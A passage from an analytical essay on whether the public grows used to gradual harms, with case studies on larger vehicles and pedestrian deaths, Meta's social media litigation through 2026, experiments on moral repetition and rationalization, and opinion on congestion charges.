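Keller and colleagues wrote that the public and policymakers had given immense attention to drunk and distracted driving, but much less to vehicle size. This is a journalist's judgement rather than a count of complaints, so it doesn't provide a reaction rate. There was some protest, but nothing like the anger at cars in the 1920s. In August 2024 Mary Gay Scanlon, a congresswoman from Pennsylvania, introduced a bill to require federal standards for hood height, bumper design and driver visibility, according to Kids and Car Safety's *Sharing the Road*.

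The simplest explanation is that most people did not know. Each death has a more obvious explanation than hood height, such as a dark road or a driver who had been drinking, and the effect of height appears only in comparisons of thousands of crashes. Even the regulator's own finding was easy to miss. Smart Growth America's *Bigger vehicles are directly resulting in more deaths of people walking* cites a 2015 federal report that noted, on page 90 of 195, that SUVs and pickups were two to three times as likely as cars to kill a pedestrian they hit. This matches the row in the delivery robot table where few residents knew of the injuries, not the row for habituation.

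The growth was harder to notice because it was slow. Eight inches of extra height in 30 years is about a quarter of an inch a year, and a buyer compares a new truck with last year's trucks, not with those of 1996. This explanation is the closest to habituation, and Americans have plausibly got used to the sight of very large pickups. But that doesn't mean they have stopped minding the deaths, and none of these studies looked for evidence that they had.

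Government rules and company profits explain the growth of vehicles better than they explain the lack of protest. After 2008 the federal government based fuel-economy targets on a vehicle's footprint, roughly the area between its wheels. Hurd (2026) writes in *75% More Pedestrians Have Been Killed Since 2009* that manufacturers could therefore pollute more if they made their vehicles larger. But the rules cannot have started a boom that was already under way in the 1990s, and a vehicle's footprint does not include the height of its hood. Economists had feared the opposite side effect. Tyndall recounts that in 1989 Robert Crandall and John Graham argued that fuel-economy standards would cause deaths by making cars smaller.

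Hurd adds that larger vehicles earn manufacturers more money, which gives them a reason to promote them. Consumer Reports, a product-testing organisation, measured the hood height of a Jeep Gladiator at 45.5 inches and noted that Jeep advertised the truck as able to "conquer" the road. Such advertising could make size seem attractive, which is closer to Selinger and Rhee's favorably disposed normalization than to habituation. It could also appeal to people who already wanted a big truck.

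Buyers had good reasons to want large vehicles, which protect the people inside them, carry more and give the driver a higher seat. But some of that safety comes from putting other people in more danger. Tyndall cites a 2004 study by Michelle White, who estimated from crashes between 1995 and 2001 that for each life saved by a driver switching from a car to a light truck (an SUV, pickup or van), 4.3 other people died. Economists call the result an arms race, because each large vehicle gives the next buyer a reason to get one too. This is a form of lock-in, since a parent who would prefer a small car may sensibly decide against one when the other vehicles on the road are large.

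The arms race in vehicle size also helps to explain why there was little public opposition. By 2021, 78% of new passenger vehicles were light trucks, so a campaign against them would have asked most new buyers to give up something they valued. Those buyers accepted the trend largely by adapting to it, since a larger vehicle gave them more protection. Pedestrians bore the added risk without that protection, though many of them were also drivers.

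Manufacturers did respond when the victims were other motorists. According to IIHS's *New study suggests today's SUVs are more lethal to pedestrians than cars*, they lowered the bumpers and other energy-absorbing parts of SUVs to line up with those of cars. After that, SUVs were no more dangerous to people in other vehicles than cars of similar weight were. White's figure is therefore probably out of date for motorists, but manufacturers made no comparable change to protect pedestrians.

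None of these sources cites a document in which a manufacturer counted on the public getting used to pedestrian deaths. The researchers worked mostly from crash records and vehicle measurements, so they would have been unlikely to find one. The manufacturers GAO interviewed did know that visibility was a problem, because they had tested it and developed warning systems and automatic brakes. But there was so little protest that a manufacturer could keep enlarging its trucks without having to predict when it would fade.

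### What regulators have done

American safety rules have sometimes protected people inside vehicles while increasing the danger to those outside. GAO's *Could Blind Spots in Larger Vehicles Be Putting Pedestrians and Cyclists* (2026) gives the example of standards requiring roofs to withstand a rollover. Many manufacturers met them with thicker pillars beside the windshield, which block more of the driver's view.

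In September 2024 NHTSA proposed a standard for how well a vehicle's hood must protect a pedestrian's head in a collision. It would cover pickups and large SUVs as well as cars, and NHTSA estimated it would save 67 lives a year, or about 1% of current pedestrian deaths. FR Tracker's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Pedestrian Head Protection* (2024) lists it as a proposed rule with no effective date.

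NHTSA also decided in 2024 to add pedestrian tests to the safety ratings it publishes for car buyers. Its *New Car Assessment Program Final Decision Notice* (2024) adopted most of the European methods, starting with model year 2026, but NHTSA (2025) later delayed the start by a year. The first results, published on 18 September 2026 in NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Releases First-Ever Pedestrian Safety Test Results*, show that 102 models of the 2027 model year, from 10 manufacturers, met the criteria.

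A manufacturer can still sell a vehicle that fails these pedestrian safety tests, because they only produce ratings. The tests fire dummy heads at the hood and windshield, and dummy legs at the hood's edge and the bumper. So they may miss some of the worst injuries from the tallest vehicles, whose grilles and hood edges hit people in the head and chest.

Automatic braking could prevent some of these crashes. A 2024 Transportation Department rule requires new vehicles to brake for pedestrians and other vehicles in a series of demanding tests, and major manufacturers have until September 2029 to comply. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed delaying this deadline to September 2031. The public can still comment on the proposal, although the title of NHTSA's announcement, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, makes the delay sound final.

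NHTSA said it extended the deadline for automatic emergency braking (AEB) because systems on 2025 models still had trouble avoiding collisions at high speed and in low light. Cathy Chase, who leads a coalition of safety groups and insurers, called the delay unnecessary in *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026). She pointed out that the original deadline gave manufacturers more than five years to comply, and that about 90% of new cars already had some form of automatic braking.

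Both can be right about the technology. In December IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reported that 20 manufacturers had kept a voluntary promise to fit automatic brakes to nearly all their vehicles up to 10,000 pounds. The rule would require much better brakes than the promise did, and the conditions in which current systems perform worst include the dark, when most pedestrian deaths occur. There is good reason to expect manufacturers to need more time, but each year of delay means more deaths that better brakes might have prevented.

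## Social media: from early protest to the verdicts of 2026

Trucks grew too gradually to provoke a sudden protest, but Facebook changed its users' home page on a single day, 5 September 2006. The new page, called News Feed, was a running list of what their friends had just done on the site, such as joining a group or ending a relationship. Within days, more than 700,000 users had joined a Facebook group against it. That protest soon ended, but complaints that social media harms children started later and kept growing. In August 2026 they led Facebook's parent company, Meta, to agree to pay American states up to $17 billion.

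### News Feed

News Feed showed people only what they could already have found. A student who wondered whether a classmate was still single previously had to check the classmate's profile and notice that a line had changed, but now Facebook announced the change to all the classmate's friends. In *Facebook's Privacy Trainwreck* (2008), the researcher danah boyd compared the experience to shouting over loud music just as the music stops.

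Facebook had about 9.5 million users at the time, so roughly one in thirteen joined the protest group. Mark Zuckerberg first told users to calm down. Three days after the launch he apologised and let users control which of their actions appeared in the feed, but he kept the feed. According to David Kirkpatrick's history *The Facebook Effect* (2010), users viewed 12 billion pages in August 2006 and 22 billion in October. By 2012 Facebook had a billion users, and other platforms had their own feeds.

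The jump in page views is weaker evidence of acceptance than it looks, because most users were students, who were on holiday in August, and Facebook opened the site to anyone with an email address in late September. Still, the protesters could have left for MySpace, which was much larger, but there was no mass departure.

Adaptation explains most of this. The new controls met part of the objection, and people found the feed a convenient way to keep up with friends. Habituation may have helped, since students who checked the site several times a day saw the feed often enough to get used to it quickly. But the Carnegie Mellon students whom Stutzman and his colleagues followed kept reducing what strangers could see until 2009, which suggests that they still cared about exposure.

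In November 2007 Facebook launched Beacon, which told people's friends what they had bought on other websites. About 50,000 people joined a protest by the campaign group MoveOn. This was a far smaller share of users than had protested in 2006, as Hartzog's cycle predicts for a second product, though Beacon also affected only people who shopped at its partner sites. Facebook still retreated much further than it had over News Feed. Within a month it required users' permission for Beacon and let them switch it off, and in 2009 it agreed to shut the service down to settle a lawsuit. Usefulness explains the two outcomes better than familiarity does, because users had got something out of News Feed but got almost nothing out of Beacon.

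### Cambridge Analytica and the $25 billion penalty

The controls of 2006 governed what friends could see, but Facebook also let outside developers collect data through apps. A researcher used a personality quiz to gather information on as many as 87 million people, most of whom had never taken the quiz. He passed it to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. Newspapers exposed this in March 2018. In a Pew Research Center survey a few months later, 54% of adult American users said they had changed their privacy settings in the past year, and 26% said they had deleted the app from their phones. But the number of Facebook users worldwide kept growing. The FTC fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019.

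New Mexico sued Meta in 2021, and the case came to trial five years later. In September 2026 a jury found that 26 of 29 statements by the company and its leaders had been misleading, according to The Straits Times' *Meta ordered to pay US$25b to New Mexico* (2026). On 21 October Judge Francis Mathew calculated that state law would justify a penalty of more than $219 billion but reduced it to $25 billion. Meta says it will win on appeal.

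The size of the penalty is a poor measure of how much New Mexicans still mind sharing their data. The jury based its total of more than 43 million violations on the audience for each statement, which on some counts was all 2.1 million people in the state, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026). Meta objected that the jury never found that any of these people had seen the statements or been harmed. The jurors also had to decide whether Facebook had misled people, and someone who is used to sharing data can still resent being misled about who gets it.

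Even so, after the News Feed protest ended and users mostly stopped objecting to what their friends could see, regulators and courts were still penalising the company over personal information that outsiders had taken. If the amount is upheld on appeal, it will cost Meta about six weeks of its 2025 revenue, whereas the Street View penalties cost Google about an hour's revenue. Investors seemed unconcerned, and Meta's shares were up 2% after the announcement.

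### What Meta learned about teenagers

Facebook publicly acknowledged in December 2017 that people who spent a lot of time passively reading their feeds tended to feel worse, though talking with friends on the site seemed to do them good. According to a 2019 slide from its internal research, Instagram, which the company also owns, made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. An internal presentation from March 2020 reported that 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse.

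Around the same time, the company ran a pilot experiment called Project Mercury, in which people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The company ended the project, and the result became public only in a court filing in November 2025. Meta says the method was flawed. That may be true, because people who know they have given up Facebook may report feeling better simply because they expect to.

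In 2021 Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director who had returned as a consultant, worked with a team that surveyed Instagram users about bad experiences. Thirteen percent of those aged 13 to 15 said they had received an unwanted sexual advance in the previous seven days. Béjar sent the findings to Zuckerberg and other executives that October.

By then outsiders had seen the earlier research. In September 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* published the slides on body image, which Frances Haugen had copied before leaving her job as a product manager at Meta. Meta replied that the 32% referred only to girls who already had body image problems. It also said that for 11 of the 12 problems in the survey, such as loneliness and sadness, more of the girls who had the problem said Instagram helped than said it hurt. This was a fair criticism of some headlines, but the survey relied on teenagers'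 own judgments of how the app affected them, which are poor evidence of benefit as well as of harm. Meta paused its plan for a version of Instagram for children under 13.

The issue grew for five years after the slides were published, which suggests that the public had not already got used to the idea that social media was bad for teenagers. After the newspaper reports, a group of state attorneys general opened an investigation that led to a joint federal lawsuit in 2023, according to Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). The US surgeon general issued a warning about social media and young people in 2023 and asked Congress for warning labels a year later. Families and school districts filed thousands of lawsuits.

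Teenagers themselves became more worried. Pew found that the share of Americans aged 13 to 17 who thought social media had a mostly negative effect on people their age rose from 32% in 2022 to 48% in its survey published in 2025. Only 14% said it had a mostly negative effect on them personally. The gap could mean that teenagers were repeating what they had heard in the news, or that they found it easier to see the harm in their friends than in themselves.

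### The two verdicts of March 2026

The jury in Santa Fe had to decide whether Meta had broken New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act, which prohibits deceptive or unfair business practices, but did not have to diagnose any particular child. State investigators had set up accounts posing as children and recorded the sexual material and messages the accounts received. Over nearly seven weeks, the jurors also reviewed Meta's internal correspondence and reports on child safety. On 24 March they found that Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health and hidden what it knew about their sexual exploitation on its apps, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New Mexico jury says Meta harms children's mental health and safety* (2026).

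The jury arrived at the $375 million penalty by finding 75,000 violations and setting the maximum of $5,000 for each, according to a briefing by the New Mexico Department of Justice. The state had wanted $2.2 billion, which would have required 440,000 violations at that rate. Juror Linda Payton said the jury had compromised on the number of teenagers affected. Meta disagreed with the verdict and promised to appeal. A spokesperson quoted by DW said the company worked hard to keep people safe and was open about the difficulty of finding "bad actors or harmful content".

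The next day a jury in Los Angeles decided a narrower case. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman called K.G.M. in court papers, had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. She said their design had made her a compulsive user and worsened her depression. The jurors had to decide whether Meta and YouTube had designed their products negligently or failed to warn users of the danger, and whether this was a substantial factor in the harm to her, even if it was not the only or main cause. Snap and TikTok had settled with her before the trial.

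Her lawyer, Mark Lanier, showed the jury a message in which a Meta employee called Instagram a drug and her colleagues "basically pushers", and Google documents that compared some of Google's own products to a casino. He also cited Project Myst, Meta's survey of 1,000 teenagers and their parents, which he said found that children who had been through trauma or stress were especially prone to compulsive use and that parental supervision made little difference.

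Meta argued that the woman's troubles came from a turbulent home life and that none of her therapists had named social media as the cause. YouTube said that she had watched its endless stream of short videos for an average of only about a minute a day. After the verdict, a Google spokesman called YouTube "a responsibly built streaming platform, not a social media site", according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026).

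The jury found both companies liable after about 43 hours of deliberation. Fox Business' *Jury finds Meta, Google liable in landmark social media addiction trial* reports that the award was $6 million, half in compensation and half in punitive damages. Meta owed 70% of each half and Google, YouTube's owner, owed 30%. Meta's share came to $4.2 million, which the company took in every eleven minutes in 2025. The case mattered because the court had chosen it as a test for thousands of others, and 3,000 verdicts of that size would cost $18 billion.

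A federal law, Section 230, shields platforms from liability for what users post, so neither case would have reached a jury on that basis. The lawyers instead attacked the companies' own conduct, including features such as autoplay and endless feeds. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) argues that this is a trick that treats editorial decisions as product defects and guts Section 230 without repealing it. The objection has some force, since a feed with nothing interesting in it would not hook anyone, but a notification that arrives at three in the morning does harm whatever the message says.

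These documents show that people inside Meta knew of possible harms and that the company carried on, much as Bosworth had imagined in his memo. They are not evidence that Meta was waiting for the public to get used to the harms. The New Mexico jury found that Meta had concealed what it knew, which implies that it was relying on the public not knowing about them.

### Appeals, settlements and a second trial

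The March verdicts were followed by a rush of settlements, so later juries have decided very little about harm to teenagers.

| Date in 2026 | Dispute | Outcome | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 March | New Mexico, child safety | Jury: $375 million | Meta said it would appeal |
| 25 March | Los Angeles, K.G.M. | Jury: $6 million | Meta and YouTube have appealed |
| August | New Mexico, public nuisance | Judge: $567 million fund and new safeguards | Meta disputes the claims |
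| 26 August | State attorneys general | Settlement: up to $17 billion over ten years | Needed court approval when announced |
| 21 October | New Mexico, privacy | Judge, after a jury verdict: $25 billion | Meta said it would appeal |
| 30 October to 2 November | Los Angeles, two teenagers | Meta and Snap settled after the trial began | Closed without a verdict |

In June, the Los Angeles trial judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Meta appealed in July (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026), and YouTube also appealed (NewsRadio WFLA, *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict*, 2026). The companies did not have to pay to end every later claim. A Florida teenager settled with YouTube, TikTok and Snap, then dropped his claim against Meta days before the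 trial (Constantin, *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case*, 2026).

The second Los Angeles trial concerned two girls from Illinois and Mississippi who said they had started using YouTube as early as age three. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reports that Meta settled with one girl just before the trial and, two days after jury selection began, with the other. YouTube and TikTok had settled earlier. Snap, the last defendant, settled on 2 November, according to Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026). The first school district due for trial had also settled with all the companies.

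The second phase of New Mexico's child safety case against Meta was tried without a jury from 4 to 22 May, according to New Mexico Courts' *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). In August, Chief Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Meta had created a public nuisance, a legal term for harm to the community as a whole. Tech Policy Press quotes his finding that Meta's platforms were "a significant contributing cause" of a teenage mental health crisis in the state. He ordered the company to pay for measures against the harm and to check ages more strictly. PBS notes that many of the safeguards depend on age checks, and that it is unclear what proof of age a child could provide.

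The settlement with the states changes the product the most. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), users under 18 will have a two-hour daily limit and be blocked from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift these restrictions. Meta may not show minors how many likes a post has, and an independent auditor will check on the company. The daily limit drops to one hour if other platforms accept similar terms. This clause addresses the problem that teenagers locked out of Instagram can open TikTok instead.

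The money is easier for Meta to bear, since $17 billion over ten years works out to about three days of its 2025 revenue per year. The deal also ended the states' trial in Oakland before Zuckerberg was due to testify. Meta had already added separate teenage accounts with stronger protections, which it could cite as evidence that it had been making its product safer. Béjar testified in Oakland that the company still put time spent on its apps ahead of users' well-being.

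### How much harm social media does to teenagers

Techdirt also complains that the verdicts assume a scientific finding that many experts reject. Researchers do disagree, and good studies have produced conflicting results.

The strongest evidence of harm comes from Facebook's early spread through American colleges, which it reached at different times after 2004. *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), by the economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin, compares students' answers to a health survey before and after Facebook arrived, with colleges that did not have it yet as the control group. Mental health worsened where Facebook arrived, by about a fifth of the effect that other research attributes to losing a job. Students did not choose when their college got the site, so it is unlikely that the decline appeared only because unhappy people were drawn to it.

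But the study covered college students, and its comparison works only for the period when some colleges still lacked Facebook, which was mostly before News Feed existed. It therefore can't show that endless feeds or autoplay harm a thirteen-year-old girl. The study found signs that the harm came from students comparing themselves unfavourably with others, which could also apply to younger users.

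Qiqi Cheng and colleagues at the University of Manchester followed about 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14 over three school years. In a study published around the end of 2025, they found that boys and girls who used social media more than usual in one year did not have more symptoms of anxiety or depression in the next. This is better evidence than a simple comparison of heavy and light users, who differ in many other ways. But the study relies on pupils' own reports of their use, and a yearly survey could miss a harm that comes and goes within weeks.

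Both results could be right. Suppose a whole class moves its social life onto Instagram and everyone in it becomes a little lonelier, including the pupils who hardly use the app. Comparing a pupil's years of heavier and lighter use would miss this harm, but comparing colleges with and without Facebook would detect it. An average effect near zero is also compatible with serious harm to a few children, and K.G.M. had to prove only that she herself was harmed. An average that small is much harder to reconcile with the claim that social media is the main cause of the decline in teenagers' mental health.

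### Australia's minimum age

While researchers still disagreed, Australia's parliament passed a law in November 2024 that requires large platforms to take reasonable steps to keep people under 16 from having accounts. Companies that break it can be fined up to A$49.5 million, but there are no penalties for children or parents. The law took effect on 10 December 2025 and covers Instagram, Facebook, TikTok, Snapchat, YouTube and several others.

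In January 2026 the government announced that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. Australia has only about 2.5 million people aged 8 to 15, so the number must include many duplicate or abandoned accounts, and it doesn't measure how many children stayed on by lying about their age. The government was evidently dissatisfied, because by October a minister had said it would sue Facebook and TikTok over alleged breaches, according to The Straits Times. After less than a year, it is too early to know whether the law has improved teenagers' mental health.

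Public support for the law bears on whether familiarity wears down objections. In a YouGov poll shortly before parliament voted, 77% of Australians supported the minimum age, up from 61% three months earlier. Politicians had been promoting the idea, which probably accounts for much of the increase. Still, after eighteen years of Facebook, most Australians were willing to take it away from their children.

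### Why one protest faded and the other grew

The American government's survey of high school students gives a rough way to compare objection with harm. The share who reported persistent sadness or hopelessness was 28% in 2011, 42% in 2021 and 40% in 2023. Lawsuits over social media multiplied between the 2021 and 2023 surveys, so the reaction rate almost certainly rose, however much of the sadness social media caused. Awareness had also changed because Meta's research was now public, which makes this the reverse of the delivery robot example, in which newspapers lost interest.

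Familiarity may have delayed the response, but it did not prevent the lawsuits. Instagram was nearly eleven years old when the slides came out, and parents had long been used to seeing children with phones. But parents who did not know about the research also had less reason to object, and Section 230 discouraged lawyers from suing. The record does not show how much of the delay each factor caused.

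The two protests also involved different people. The students who objected to News Feed came to enjoy it, and they could judge its effects on themselves. Many of the people behind the later lawsuits are parents, who saw harm to their children and got little from the product in return. Teenagers don't all seem resigned in the way Draper and Turow describe. While 45% told Pew that they spent too much time on social media, 44% said they had cut back.

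Facebook's feed is in dispute again. In 2006 it was a plain list of friends' actions. Facebook and its rivals later added personalised selection and endless scrolling, which plaintiffs suing the companies blame for compulsive use. Under its settlement with the states, Meta must offer users under 18 a feed that is not personalised.

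## Experiments on repeated exposure and on accepting what has already happened

Facebook's News Feed became familiar and useful at the same time, so we can't tell from its history how much of the later calm came from familiarity alone. Experimenters who vary only how often people encounter something find that repetition makes people condemn wrongdoing slightly less. Opinion has moved much further when a disputed policy took effect, as with Stockholm's congestion charge.

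### Reading about the same wrong again

Daniel Effron, a psychologist at London Business School, ran seven experiments with 3,301 people for *The moral repetition effect* (2022). Participants read short descriptions of bad behaviour, repeating some, and rated how unethical the behaviour was. They judged behaviour less harshly if they had already read about it, whether it was business misconduct, sharing fake news or an everyday wrong. In two experiments that used headlines about companies, the difference in ratings was about 3 points on a 0–100 scale. But only minutes passed between readings, so the effect could have worn off by the following day.

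Pillai, Fazio and Effron (2023), in *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical*, tested this in people's daily lives. For 15 days they texted five headlines a day to 607 American adults and paid them to reply with how interesting each one was. Eight of the headlines were false stories about unnamed companies, such as a cosmetics company harming animals, and the rest were true stories used as filler. On day 16, participants rated the eight false stories and eight new ones in a final survey. Counting that survey, each person saw two of the original eight stories twice, two four times, two eight times and two sixteen times. The researchers rotated the headlines between groups, so each story was new to some people and familiar to others.

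Participants rated the familiar stories 79.40 for unethicality and the new ones 80.85, a very small difference. If the differences between each person's ratings of familiar and new stories follow a bell curve, the paper's effect size (0.12) means that about 55% of people were more lenient towards the familiar stories and 45% were harsher.

A small shift in the average can still matter if only the angriest people act. If the ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 25 points, and the top 5% of people complain, moving the whole curve down by 1.45 points would reduce complainers from 50 in 1,000 to about 44. That is a fall of about 11%, compared with 75% in the invented example of the delivery robots.

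More repetition had more effect, but each extra viewing added less. The researchers fitted a logarithmic curve:

fall in rating = 0.80 × ln(number of viewings)

On this curve, the second viewing lowers the rating by 0.55 points and all sixteen lower it by 2.2, but the sixteenth lowers it by only 0.05. The curve may explain why Effron had earlier found no difference between two viewings and six, because the expected gap is about 0.9 points, which an experiment could easily miss.

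Most of the effect seems to come from reduced anger. Participants felt less angry about the familiar stories, and the less angry they felt, the less unethical they found the behaviour. In the researchers' model, repetition accounted for 1.43 points, of which 0.97 came through reduced anger and 0.25 through the behaviour seeming less unusual. Participants rated their anger and the wrongdoing in the same survey, so the analysis can't prove that one caused the other. But Effron had found earlier that the effect disappeared when he told people to judge by reason instead of emotion. If that holds outside experiments, a regulator applying a written standard should be less affected than someone writing an angry complaint.

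Repetition also made the false stories more believable. Familiar stories scored 51.12 for truth and new ones 47.33, so belief rose by more points than condemnation fell. Someone who doesn't believe that a company harmed animals has no reason to complain, so repeated coverage could increase the number of complaints even while it slightly calms the people who already believed the story.

Later experiments have mostly replicated the effect. Brady and Effron (2025) report five experiments with 3,939 people in *Affective and cognitive underpinnings of moral condemnation*. They published their plans in advance and made each repetition come from a different news outlet or person, as it would if a story were spreading. The table shows two of these experiments, from the paper's supplement, alongside the earlier results.

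| Experiment | People | Fall in unethicality rating after repetition (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Effron, two experiments with headlines, each in one sitting | 1,261 | 3.11 |
| Pillai and colleagues, text messages over 15 days | 607 | 1.45 |
| Brady and Effron, different news outlets | 1,003 | 1.87 |
| Brady and Effron, different social media users | 807 | 3.09 |

Hearing about a scandal from several sources can also make people condemn it more, because it suggests that many others are outraged. In one experiment, Brady and Effron told participants that each repeated story had drawn more than a million negative reactions. Repetition still dulled participants' feelings, but it no longer made them condemn the behaviour less. A company that hopes people will tire of a scandal is therefore relying on them not seeing how many others are angry.

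All these participants read about harm to others and did not live with it themselves. Nobody measured whether they would have signed a petition or stopped buying from the company.

### Accepting what has just taken effect

Kristin Laurin, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia, thinks people reconcile themselves to an unwelcome change when they feel stuck with it, a process called rationalization. It doesn't depend on repeated exposure, so opinion should shift almost as soon as the change takes effect. Laurin tested this in three field studies in *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018).

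The first study concerned San Francisco's ban on selling plastic water bottles. Laurin surveyed residents recruited through Facebook advertisements. Those who answered on the Tuesday after the ban began were more positive about it than those who answered on the Tuesday before, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*. However, the two groups were different people, and opponents may have been less willing to fill in a survey once they had lost.

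In the second study, Laurin asked 248 smokers in Ontario how much of their smoking they did in places where a new law was about to ban it, such as parks and restaurant patios. She later asked them again. Those who answered after the ban began remembered doing less of their smoking there than they had first reported, while those who answered just before it gave much the same answer as the first time. Laurin thinks the smokers adjusted their memories to make the law seem less of a loss. They may also have been guessing at their old habits from their new ones, or been reluctant to admit to something that had become illegal.

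In the third study, the only one whose plan was published in advance, Laurin surveyed the same 621 Americans about Donald Trump's presidency in December 2016, in the week before his inauguration in January 2017 and in the three days after it. They viewed it more favourably once he took office, including many who had wanted another candidate or thought he performed badly at the ceremony. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* reports that the shift did not depend on whether people said they had recently learned something that changed their opinion of him, which makes it harder to explain as a response to new information.

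Despite this effect, millions of Americans marched against Trump the day after the inauguration, and his approval in Gallup's polls fell from 45% in his first days to below 40% by the end of March. Laurin measured a shift over a few days, which later events could easily reverse.

She concluded that polls taken before a policy begins will overestimate how much people will oppose it afterwards. A company could take this as a reason to launch a product before trying to win public support for it. But her explanation applies only if people feel they cannot escape the change, and a customer who can delete an app is much less trapped than a smoker who faces a fine.

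### Support for congestion charges

Several cities charge people for driving into their busiest areas, and researchers have followed opinion about these charges for years. Stockholm introduced one as a trial in January 2006, despite strong public opposition and its mayor's earlier promise not to. *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* (Eliasson, 2014) compared six surveys that asked residents how they would vote on the charge.

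| Survey | Stage | In favour, among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Before the trial | 43% |
| 2005 | Just before the trial | 34% |
| Spring 2006 | During the trial | 53% |
| December 2007 | After the charge returned permanently | 65% |
| 2010 | Permanent charge | 67% |
| 2011 | Permanent charge | 68% |

The charge cut traffic into and out of the inner city by about a fifth, and congestion by 30% to 50%. Most commentators concluded that residents had seen these benefits and changed their minds, which would be adaptation.

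Eliasson found that this explained only a minor part of the change. The share of residents who believed the charge reduced congestion rose a little in 2006 but had returned to roughly its 2004 level by 2010 and 2011, while support stayed high. Support rose among people who thought the charge had achieved a lot and also among those who thought it had achieved nothing, more than tripling from its lowest point in the latter group. Among drivers who paid often, support went from 15% to 53%, although they had the most to lose.

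These answers may understate the role of the benefits, because people underestimated how much their own habits had changed. The changes drivers reported implied a 5% to 10% fall in traffic, but private car trips fell by about 30%. People who did not notice that they were driving less might also not have connected a quicker bus ride with the charge. Many fears, such as overcrowded trains and technical breakdowns, also proved unfounded. Eliasson accepts that relief played some part but thinks it too small to explain a similar rise in every group.

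The problem with habituation as an explanation is that people can't get used to a charge they aren't paying. The city switched the charge off before the referendum of September 2006, in which 53% voted to keep it, and did not bring it back for about a year. Support rose by 12 points between the surveys of 2006 and 2007, even though residents spent more than half of that time not paying. The real rise was nearer 9 points, because the 2007 survey covered only the city, where support was usually about 3 points higher than in the wider county. The referendum is a more plausible cause, because it turned a broken promise into a decision that voters had made themselves. Newspaper coverage had also become more positive. Before the trial, 39% of articles on the charge were negative and 3% positive, but during it 22% were negative and 42% positive.

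Residents also forgot that they had changed their minds. In the 2006 survey, 29% of people were supporters who said they had become more positive that year. When researchers asked in 2007 about the same year, only 13% of voters remembered becoming more positive. A company that surveyed its customers only after a launch could therefore mistake converts for people who had never objected.

Gothenburg, in Sweden, introduced its congestion charge in 2013. In *Why experience changes attitudes to congestion pricing*, Börjesson, Eliasson and Hamilton (2016) tried to separate the possible reasons why opinion improved there, using two rounds of a postal survey to compare what residents had expected with what they experienced. They concluded that the main reason was *status quo bias*, a preference for an arrangement because it is the existing one, and that none of the improvement came from benefits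 being larger than people had expected. This is close to what Laurin found. The benefits may still have been real, since people can get exactly the benefits they expected and become more favourable for another reason.

The preference for the existing arrangement had limits. Support in Gothenburg rose from 27% just before the charge began to 51% in a poll in late 2014, but 55% of voters chose to abolish it in a referendum that September. The city kept the charge and raised it in 2015 to help pay for new transport projects, including an expensive rail tunnel that was itself losing support. *The Swedish Congestion Charges* (Börjesson and Kristoffersson, 2017) reports that support for the charge had declined again by March 2016. *Long‑Term Effects of the Swedish Congestion Charges* describes a slight decline in Swedish support after the two cities revised their systems. People who had accepted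 one charge had not agreed to a higher one, which is a problem for a company that plans to extend a product in small steps.

New York began charging drivers to enter much of Manhattan in January 2025, and polls there have been less consistent. Streetsblog New York City's *Siena poll support for congestion pricing keeps rising* (2025) reports that support among city voters rose from 32% in December 2024 to 42% in March, while opposition fell from 56% to 35%. But TollRoadsNews' *MTA Congestion Pricing Has Gained More Acceptance According To New Poll* (2025) cites a Quinnipiac poll from the same March in which 54% of city residents opposed the charge and 41% supported it. In a statewide poll in June, Siena College (2025) found that 44% of voters wanted to end the charge and 37% wanted to keep it, a slightly less favourable result than in May.

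A year after New York's congestion charge began, the transport authority reported that traffic in the zone was down 11%, according to CBS News' *Gov. Kathy Hochul, NYC Mayor Zohran Mamdani celebrate 1 year of congestion*. WNYC's *Congestion Pricing One Year Later* described the political uproar as largely over. New Yorkers had less traffic and had also had a year to get used to the charge, and either could explain why the uproar died down.

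A congestion charge is an imperfect comparison for a harmful product because drivers know exactly what they pay, an elected government gets the money, and the policy is meant to reduce the harm that cars do to other people. Still, the Swedish surveys show that a large share of the public can come to accept a cost without attributing much of their acceptance to its benefits.

### How people judge a changing harm

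Acceptance of a gradually changing harm also depends on the baseline people compare it with. Moore and colleagues found that for weather this baseline is only a few years old. Suppose a region warms by 0.04°C a year and its residents compare each year with the one five years before. Each year then seems only 0.2°C warmer than normal, even after fifty years, when the region has warmed by 2°C. When Moore and colleagues applied their estimated baseline to climate projections, they found that temperatures would hardly seem unusual to people at any point this century.

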